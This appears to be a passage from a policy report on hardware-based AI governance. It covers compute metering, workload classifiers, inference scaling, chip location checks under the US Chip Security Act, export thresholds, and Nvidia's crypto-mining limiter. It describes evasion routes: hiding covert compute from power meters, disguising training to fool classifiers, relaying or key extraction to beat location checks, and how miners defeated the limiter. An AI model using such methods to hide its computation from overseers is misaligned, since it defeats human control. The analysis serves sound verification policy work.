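The flexHEG estimates may be optimistic. Supporters wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the design by April 2026. Existing counters cover the most chips, because every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides the basic readings. Allowance blocks exist only in designs for future chips, and they need the most contact with the outside. They must also send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry operators who keep a data center offline to protect its secrets.

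### The same count from training and from service

A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and uses 40 percent of that capacity during training performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Until the government revoked it in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would need about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. Each chip's meter would show heavy use every day for three months, so the run would be easy to notice.

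Inference for a single user would use up an allowance much more slowly than training. The 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8 bits per weight needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. With one user, an H100 produces about 48 tokens a second and uses about 0.3 percent of its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. An allowance that would last one day in the training run would last about 60 days here, even if the chip generated text continuously.

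The count rises when the chip serves several users at once:

| Users served at once | Tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.3 percent |
| 10 | 480 | 3 percent |
| 60 | 2,900 | 20 percent |
| 295 | 14,000 | 100 percent |

These are upper limits because the chip must also store and read data about each conversation, and the weights alone fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Operators therefore often spread a model of this size over several chips.

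With 60 users, each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A fleet of 32,000 such chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, after producing about 700 trillion tokens of ordinary service. The number of chips, the rate, the duration and the total would all match the training example, so counting operations cannot distinguish the two and clearly fails the measurement condition.

### Other things a meter could count

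**Tokens** are the closest unit to what a user receives. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request, including the hidden ones a model uses to reason. But the provider's software does the counting, while the chip only performs arithmetic. A dishonest provider could misreport the total, and nobody outside would count the tokens when people run a model on their own machines. The arithmetic per token also varies with the model, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much as a 7-billion-parameter one.

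Counting **bytes read from memory** would reveal a chip that serves one user, because such a chip reads at full speed all day. But a chip that serves 60 users reads the weights at the same rate, so this count would miss most of the extra output. Counting both operations and bytes works better. The chip performs about 2 operations per byte for one user and 120 for 60, so the ratio indicates how many users share each reading of the weights. Training also has a high ratio, however, so a busy service could still be mistaken for training. The method would not work on specialized inference chips with little or no external memory, such as Groq's.

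An inspector can measure **energy** use from outside the chip. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work with less energy than the inspector must allow for it, and use the difference for hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia's A100 GPU to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116 percent of the machine's capacity, which is possible because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 percent. Strong extra restrictions, which can include having the inspector rerun the declared work under the same conditions, lowered the worst case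 to 5.9 percent.

Even the lowest figure allows a lot of hidden computation in a large cluster. The 32,000 chips in the training example could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at full speed. If the A100 results applied to this cluster, 41 percent of that capacity would be enough for a second, hidden run of 10²⁶ operations. The most restricted case would still allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

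**Chip-hours** are simpler, because they depend only on the number of chips and how long they run. The example run takes about 69 million chip-hours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists operating hours among the things hardware could measure without exposing private data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that a data center keep a register of its chips' work and let inspectors rerun some of that work. The operator would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would not have to classify every chip's activity, but they would need a computing cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

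**Traffic between chips** separates training from inference more clearly. Groups of chips training copies of a 70-billion-parameter model together need to exchange adjustments to all the weights. At two bytes per weight, one full set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes. A chip serving 60 users sends out little more than 10 kilobytes of text per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore favor a limit like RAND's Fixed Set, with groups of, for example, 128 chips. Such a group could serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

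Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken this limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, already weakens it because this kind of training requires fewer exchanges between chips, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes.

### Recognizing training by its signature

A monitor can also check a chip's activity for the pattern that training produces. For each token, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because the chip must calculate how to adjust the weights as well as produce an output. It then updates the weights, which changes its power use in a recognizable way.

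In April 2026, Ansari reported that classifiers had identified AI training in cooperative settings with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on workloads disguised to fool them. Two studies have since run such tests.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine basic readings once a second while running 162 workloads on nine Nvidia GPU models. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained their classifier to recognize them. Across all the workloads, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. That error rate would produce many false alarms in a large data center, so a flag could justify further investigation but not a penalty.

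The classifier did worse on some disguises it had not seen before. It recognized 43 to 87 percent of the hardest ones, which ran on a single GPU and were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When training used several GPUs, the classifier recognized at least 99.6 percent of it, even with an unfamiliar disguise, partly because communication between the GPUs revealed it. This is encouraging for rules on large training runs, although the largest tests used only eight GPUs. The results also assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings, which no current GPU guarantees.

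A sensor outside the chip can help identify its workload. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took 10 million samples a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, which mixed a light form of training with ordinary inference. Adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power during weight updates raised this to at least 98 percent.

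The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, and every training recording contained a complete weight update, whereas a short sample taken during an inspection might miss one. An inspector would also need physical access to install and guard the probes. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses recordings of training hidden inside a declared inference service, which is closer to what an inspector would face.

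A reliable classifier would suit an agreement that restricts training but not inference. It would not help with a rule on inference, because it would label a harmful use of a model as inference and allow it.

### Capability bought with inference

Laws that set thresholds on training compute assume that it roughly indicates what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this assumption is breaking down because developers can also improve a model's answers by having it compute for longer. Ord cites evidence that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times as much training. On that basis, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference, while remaining below both the EU and the former US thresholds.

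The extra computation can be very small compared with a training run. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ operations. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, using 10,000 times as much inference to produce it takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. One chip working at the rate in the training example could do this in about an hour, which a meter set to detect a run of 69 million chip-hours would not register.

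Ord notes that many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference, and that the gains are greatest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. But OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Operators can spread inference across many sites more easily than training. This also weakens the scale condition, because governments would learn less by monitoring only the largest data centers.

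Adding inference to the threshold is an obvious response, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* favors including inference in measures of a model's performance. Ord sees a serious difficulty with a combined threshold because it would depend on how each user ran the model, whereas a training threshold identifies a potentially dangerous model once, before anyone uses it. One possible compromise is a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Ord acknowledges that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

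In *Beyond Training*, Ansari proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding controls where companies provide inference. The survey covers 20 such controls, and 15 build on technology that major providers already use, including token counts, customer identification and limits on request rates. Measuring the energy of each request is still speculative. The controls work best when the provider cooperates, and Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state that runs the service itself. The ratings apply only to commercial providers, and Ansari treats models running on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

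## Location checks and the US Chip Security Act

Checking a chip's location requires much less of the hardware than measuring how much the chip computes or identifying what it runs. The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could make location checks routine for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The bill would require safeguards that show whether someone has diverted a chip to China or another restricted country.

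The bill responds to chip smuggling. The research organization C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Nvidia describes the diversion as insignificant. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Commerce Department's export-control office has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

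### How a reply's travel time limits distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares three ways to locate a chip in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. GPS can be accurate to a few meters, but it works poorly inside data centers, and an attacker can fake its signals for about $200. Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks can place a device within about 500 meters in a city, but they are also easy to manipulate. Timing a signal is much less precise, with an accuracy of 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but it is much harder to fake. A delay-based check works as follows:

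1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, as it does for attestation, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
4. It halves the travel time and multiplies the result by the signal's speed to get the greatest possible distance.

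Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers. It is probably much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays.

An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot easily make it seem closer. A smuggler could put an ordinary computer beside the landmark to forward each challenge to a chip in China, but the computer cannot sign the reply without the chip's key, and forwarding the challenge takes at least as long as sending it directly.

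The limit depends on the speed the regulator assumes. IAPS warns that an owner could use dark fiber, a private cable without the usual congestion and detours. A regulator that assumed ordinary internet traffic covers 60 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time would place a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds within 600 kilometers. On a direct private cable, the chip could be 1,000 kilometers away. On a radio link, which is faster than fiber, it could be almost 1,500 kilometers away. A regulator facing a capable opponent therefore has to use the larger distance and accept a less precise answer.

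A rough location estimate can be enough to rule out a country. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or mainland China. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in less than one millisecond to rule out China completely, which leaves almost no time for network equipment to relay the messages or for the chip to sign its reply.

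IAPS distinguishes ruling out that a chip is in a restricted country from the harder problem of locating a chip anywhere in the world. It considers the first feasible in the near future with software alone, and estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Locating chips anywhere in the world still involves unsolved problems, including where to put the landmarks.

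The method works much less well for phones and for laptops on mobile networks. A round trip of 40 milliseconds is common on these networks, and a device with that delay could be up to about 4,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Shanghai, Mumbai and the north coast of Australia, so the check could not identify the country. More landmarks would not help much, because most of the delay occurs in the mobile network and would affect every measurement.

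### Prototypes, Nvidia's software and ways to evade a check

Prototypes of location checks already run on Nvidia's H100, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. They show that the chip can perform its function in a location check, but not that a worldwide network of landmarks would work reliably.

Nvidia's chips already have the communication hardware that location checks need, so the company would only have to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The update could reach chips that Nvidia has already sold, which is a major advantage over on-chip meters and off-switches. Smugglers have no reason to install it, so Nvidia might have to include it in updates that owners need for other purposes.

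In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their GPUs across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). According to the investor site Parameter, the program is voluntary and customers install it on their own machines. It converts network data and system information into map coordinates and does not let outsiders intervene. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

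This kind of software helps owners who want to know where their chips are, but an owner who wants to hide their location could leave the software uninstalled or, where it relies on internet addresses, route the traffic through another country. A regulator would need signed replies from the chips, landmark servers that the owner does not control, and a rule that penalizes owners whose chips do not reply.

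The chip's key is another weakness. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that an attacker with physical access might extract it. An ordinary computer near the landmark could then respond in place of a chip in China, and the timing would look correct. The paper proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. This method recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

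Smugglers can also disconnect the chips. The check cannot locate a disconnected chip, but a regulator with a register of chips would notice that it had stopped replying. IAPS lists a missing reply, or a sudden change in a chip's usual delay, as a reason to investigate. Some of these alarms would be false, because chips break and networks change.

The check also cannot show who is using a chip. A customer in Beijing could rent a GPU in Malaysia and use it remotely, and the chip would pass every location check. This is an especially serious limitation for inference, because prompts and answers are small and easy to send across borders. A location check can therefore help enforce rules about where hardware may go, but not about who may use a model.

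### How the bill changed

In early May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters about a plan for rules to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. But the bill that eight lawmakers from both parties introduced on May 15 focused on location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a Senate version the same month.

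The original House text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The department would also have studied further controls, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illegally acquired chips function. The bill could have led to several mechanisms that researchers have proposed for AI governance.

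The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated July 15, 2025, deleted the studies of workload verification and of changing how chips function. It extended the deadline to one year and allowed inspections or company certifications as alternatives to signals from the chip. It also stated that the Act did not direct the department to require a kill switch or a hardware-based location mechanism.

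The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the bill 42–0 in March 2026. The committee had replaced the direct requirement to verify location with a broader goal of detecting diversion. The main requirement in this version is a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has illegally reached a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

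Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the House bill, then proposed adding it to the annual defense bill. The June 2026 version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), weakened it in two ways. The department would first recommend suitable mechanisms to Congress, and the requirement would apply only as far as it was consistent with those recommendations. The March text also required the department to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, but the June text only allowed it to.

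The June text allows four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements from a US company or its subsidiary, or from another organization the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, provided the company keeps them under continuous and secure control;
- delay-based checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
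- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that the department finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are unrelated to remote attestation. The department can also choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could therefore carry out the whole Act with inspectors and paperwork, without any new control on a chip.

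Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator with enough warning could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, though the department could still require surprise visits. According to its *export controls* page, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) found delay-based checks more cost-effective than inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine delay-based checks with a few inspections.

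The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If that happened in December 2026, the June text would produce this schedule:

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | The Commerce Department reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require |
| September 2027 | It publishes proposed rules |
| December 2027 | It issues final rules and requires a mechanism for exported chips |
| December 2028 | It reports on possible improvements, and does so again in each of the next three years |
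| December 2030 | It may require improvements identified in the first of those assessments |

One year should be enough for a basic system. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends only mechanisms that the government and industry could introduce in about that time. Stronger protection against tampering would come later, if at all, because the June text leaves that decision to the department.

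The House approved its version of the 2027 defense bill on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, senators were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for their version. Rehman wrote on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December, so Congress had not yet decided whether the Act would become law or in what form.

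### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster said that when he discussed the technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes an interview *MIT Technology Review* published on November 12.

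Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster also sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as feasible. But other evidence supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since released software that estimates a chip's location.

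The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different standards. Nvidia can probably make a chip answer a timed challenge, but nobody has shown that millions of chips in dozens of countries can do so reliably while their owners try to cheat. Trade associations want developers to show that the technology works at a global scale before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this creates a trap, because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the evidence. Introducing the requirement gradually could resolve much of this disagreement, and the June text allows this by letting the department vary its requirements by region and company.

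Supporters accept that the checks would miss some violations. Senator Tom Cotton's office conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof", and AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect check would help officials decide which cases to investigate. That standard is reasonable for enforcing export controls, where each caught shipment has some value, but it would be too low for a treaty in which a few thousand missing chips could matter.

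Both supporters and opponents of the bill have commercial interests. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* reports that six companies specializing in tracking shipments of sensitive technology have endorsed the bill and say it would make US chipmakers more competitive. These companies could gain business from the bill. According to Bot Mutiny, the bill drew new attention in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive while Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, was under investigation for smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China. Megaspeed says the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

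### Which chips the bill covers

The June text defines the covered chips by export class. Class 3A090 contains advanced AI chips, 4A090 contains computers built with them, and 5A002.z contains products that use encryption and also reach the limits for AI chips. The bill adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which gives the Commerce Department some room to include chips outside these classes.

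The bill then excludes every chip that its maker did not design or market for data centers, along with ordinary central processors and most network switches. The July 2025 draft allowed the department to limit the Act to data-center products. The June text requires the department to revise the definition routinely so that it covers only those products. It also exempts chips located in the United States.

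The limits for class 3A090 date mainly from a rule the Commerce Department issued in October 2023. The rule rates a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Many chips run twice as fast when they use half as many bits, so the rating stays about the same. The H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both figures give a rating of about 15,800.

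The rule also considers performance density, which is the rating divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. (The area includes only parts made with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern chips.) Without the density test, a buyer could combine many small, efficient chips that each stayed below the limit. A data-center chip falls into class 3A090 if it meets any of these combinations:

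| Rating | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The first two combinations define the more tightly controlled group. Chips for other markets are exempt if their rating is below 4,800. Applied to manufacturers' published speeds, the formula gives these results:

| Chip | Rating | Density | Class 3A090 | June 2026 bill |
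|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 × 16 = about 15,800 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the limits | Depends on the "similar items" clause |
| Groq's first inference chip | 750 × 8 = 6,000 | 8.3 | Covered | Covered |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card | 661 × 8 = about 5,300 | 8.7 | Covered | Excluded |
| Neural processor in Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite, a laptop chip | 45 × 8 = 360 | Not relevant | Below the limits | Excluded |

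The Groq chip's classification shows that the limits can cover a chip built only for inference if it performs enough arithmetic, whatever the arithmetic is for.

The gaming card exceeds the main export limit, so the original bill would have covered it. The Tom's Hardware article *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* still described the bill in 2026 as adding tracking to high-end gaming GPUs. Under the June text, an exporter would need a licence to send the card to China but, because of the data-center exclusion, would not have to show that a card sold to, for example, Malaysia stayed out of China.

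The exclusion is intentional. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the draft it examined leaves out consumer hardware and edge devices. This avoids tracking millions of private individuals' computers and saves the department from monitoring chips that delay-based checks would often locate poorly. But it also means the bill does not cover a machine built from gaming cards, even one that can run a large model.

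### The H20 and the missing measure of memory

The original US export limits, from October 2022, applied only to chips that combined a high rating with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, for the Chinese market. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and so covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the same market, with a rating of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400.

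The H20 performs only 15 percent as many operations per second as the H100, which makes it a poor choice for training large models. But it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster (about 4 trillion bytes per second versus 3.35 trillion). The export formula includes neither memory capacity nor memory bandwidth.

That makes the H20 faster than the H100 at writing answers for a single user. The 70-billion-parameter model can produce at most about 57 tokens per second on an H20, compared with 48 on an H100. After loading the weights, the H20 also has 26 gigabytes left for conversation data, compared with 10 on the H100.

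The H20's advantage disappears when it serves many users or reads long prompts. Its arithmetic units can handle about 2,100 tokens per second for this model, a limit it would reach with about 37 simultaneous users. The H100's units can handle about 14,000, although its smaller memory may prevent it from serving enough users to reach that rate. The H20 also takes nearly seven times as long as the H100 to process a long prompt. It is therefore a good chip for some inference workloads but not a general substitute for an H100. An export rule that considers only arithmetic speed would still greatly underestimate the H20's usefulness.

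The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. In July the government changed its position and said it would grant the licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump approved sales to China of the much stronger H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with a bill that would require the government to notify Congress about sales of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to adversaries (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). Two months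 later, a Commerce Department official testified that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Tom's Hardware later reported that Nvidia had confirmed an order.

When the Commerce Department put the H200 decision into its rules in January 2026, it agreed to consider licences for China case by case if a chip's rating was below 21,000 and the bandwidth of its DRAM, the usual type of external memory, was below 6.5 trillion bytes per second. Including bandwidth makes this a better test for inference chips than arithmetic speed alone, but the rule counts only DRAM. Groq's first chip stores a model's weights in SRAM on the processor itself, so it has no DRAM bandwidth to count, even though it reads its memory far faster than an H200 does.

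These decisions also affect which chips the Chip Security Act covers. The April 2025 licence requirement did not raise the H20's rating or move it into class 3A090. The Act would therefore cover the H20 only if the department considered it "substantially similar" to the listed chips. A memory-bandwidth test in the bill would remove that uncertainty.

### China's questions about backdoors

On July 31, 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks from backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20 and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips and US experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

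Nvidia replied in a blog post the following week that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should have them. It argued that a built-in kill switch would create a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit.

A delay-based check is much less intrusive than the features in this dispute. The chip's reply reveals its identity and approximate distance from a landmark, but not its data or what it is computing, and nobody can use the check to turn the chip off. IAPS says the mechanism lets owners make verifiable claims about a chip's location and does not allow invasive monitoring.

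China's suspicion was still understandable. The original Chip Security Act would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, and lawmakers removed that provision only two weeks before the summons. A foreign buyer also cannot easily confirm that firmware written and signed by an American company does nothing except answer the challenge. Publishing the designs and code for outsiders to inspect would help, but the bill does not require it.

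This distrust could reduce a location requirement's reach, because foreign customers who fear American control may buy chips from other countries instead. The June text allows for this by letting the department waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if its other export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips not covered by the rules.

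The June text also says that the Act does not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would restrict a chip to certain places. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced GPU would need a valid operating licence before it could connect. Nvidia has told customers that its chips should never have this kind of control, but it would have to build one if the bill passed.

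## Nvidia's mining limiter and Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

However, Nvidia has previously sold chips that restricted what their owners could do. In 2021 it began making gaming cards that slowed to about half speed when they mined Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. In late 2022 Intel introduced a service for server processors that left some features switched off until the customer bought a licence. The products tested two ideas that AI governance proposals rely on, recognizing a restricted workload and checking a licence, although neither company was trying to govern AI.

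### How the limiter recognized mining

Ethereum miners competed to solve mathematical puzzles by guessing. A graphics card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that one high-end card could earn about $15 a day and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, which left few for gamers.

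Nvidia's answer was to make its next card, the RTX 3060, less attractive to miners. As Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced for the company, the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50 percent. (A driver is the software through which a computer controls a device.)

Nvidia did not publish the attributes, but the algorithm was unusually easy to recognize because it constantly fetches data from random places in memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, noted that this distinguishes it from games and even from other computing work, and had not seen the limiter slow anything else. The driver also checked the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer, which miners often reduce to fit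 many cards into one machine.

The limiter affected only Ethereum's mining algorithm and close relatives, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. An early report that miners had cracked it apparently involved a different currency, which the limiter had never covered, according to TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

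Nvidia's driver detected mining and slowed it, while the card's firmware and the chip checked that the driver was genuine. An Nvidia spokesman said this "secure handshake" prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

### How miners recovered the speed

The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021. In March, within three weeks of the launch, Nvidia undermined its own limiter by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter's code. The card's hash rate rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50, according to Notebookcheck. The signature checks did not block the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the file, but people already had copies, and Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the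 driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners used Linux, and because some other checks still worked.

In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised cards whose firmware rejected drivers older than a set version. It also extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards customers already owned kept their full speed. Customers could have avoided any new limit on those cards by keeping an old driver.

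The revised limiter lasted longer, but miners wore it down:

- In August 2021 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced a way to reach 70 percent of full speed. Miners could also use a card's whole capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time.
- In early May 2022 NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). An RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 MH/s, up from 85 to 88, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement.
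- On May 19 NiceHash reached 90 percent on the two cards with Nvidia's third version of the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. About a month later, Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver update. PC Gamer tested a card before and after the update and found that the limiter was gone (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

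Miners had a strong motive to defeat the limit. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 running at full speed made about $5 a day in profit. Halving its output would cut that by at least $2.50, so a farm with 1,000 cards would lose at least $2,500 a day, or more than $900,000 a year if prices held. One working bypass could recover all of it, because the software could be copied to every card at almost no cost.

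The limiter partly worked. Miners who mined only Ethereum apparently lost about 30 percent of their speed from August 2021 until the following May, which covered much of the time that mining remained profitable. That may have been worth the effort for a company trying to steer sales, but it would be a poor result for a safety rule, because the people most determined to break the limit escaped it first.

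### Intel's licence cycle

Intel's scheme controlled specific processor features instead of trying to recognize workloads. Most of these features were small built-in accelerators for jobs such as compression, encryption and moving data, but they also included Software Guard Extensions, an Intel trusted execution environment. Customers could either pay a single fee to activate a feature permanently or pay based on use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo.

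The Intel engineer David Box described the basic steps to Linux developers in February 2022 (Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, uses the scheme's original name), and Intel (2022) documented the details. A licence worked as follows:

1. The customer's software writes a certificate to permanent memory on the processor. The certificate contains the key that the processor will use to check licences.
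2. The software then delivers the licence, which names the features to activate and carries the processor's unique number.
3. The processor checks that the licence is authentic. It counts failed attempts and limits how many it will accept before the next restart.
4. After a restart, the features become available.
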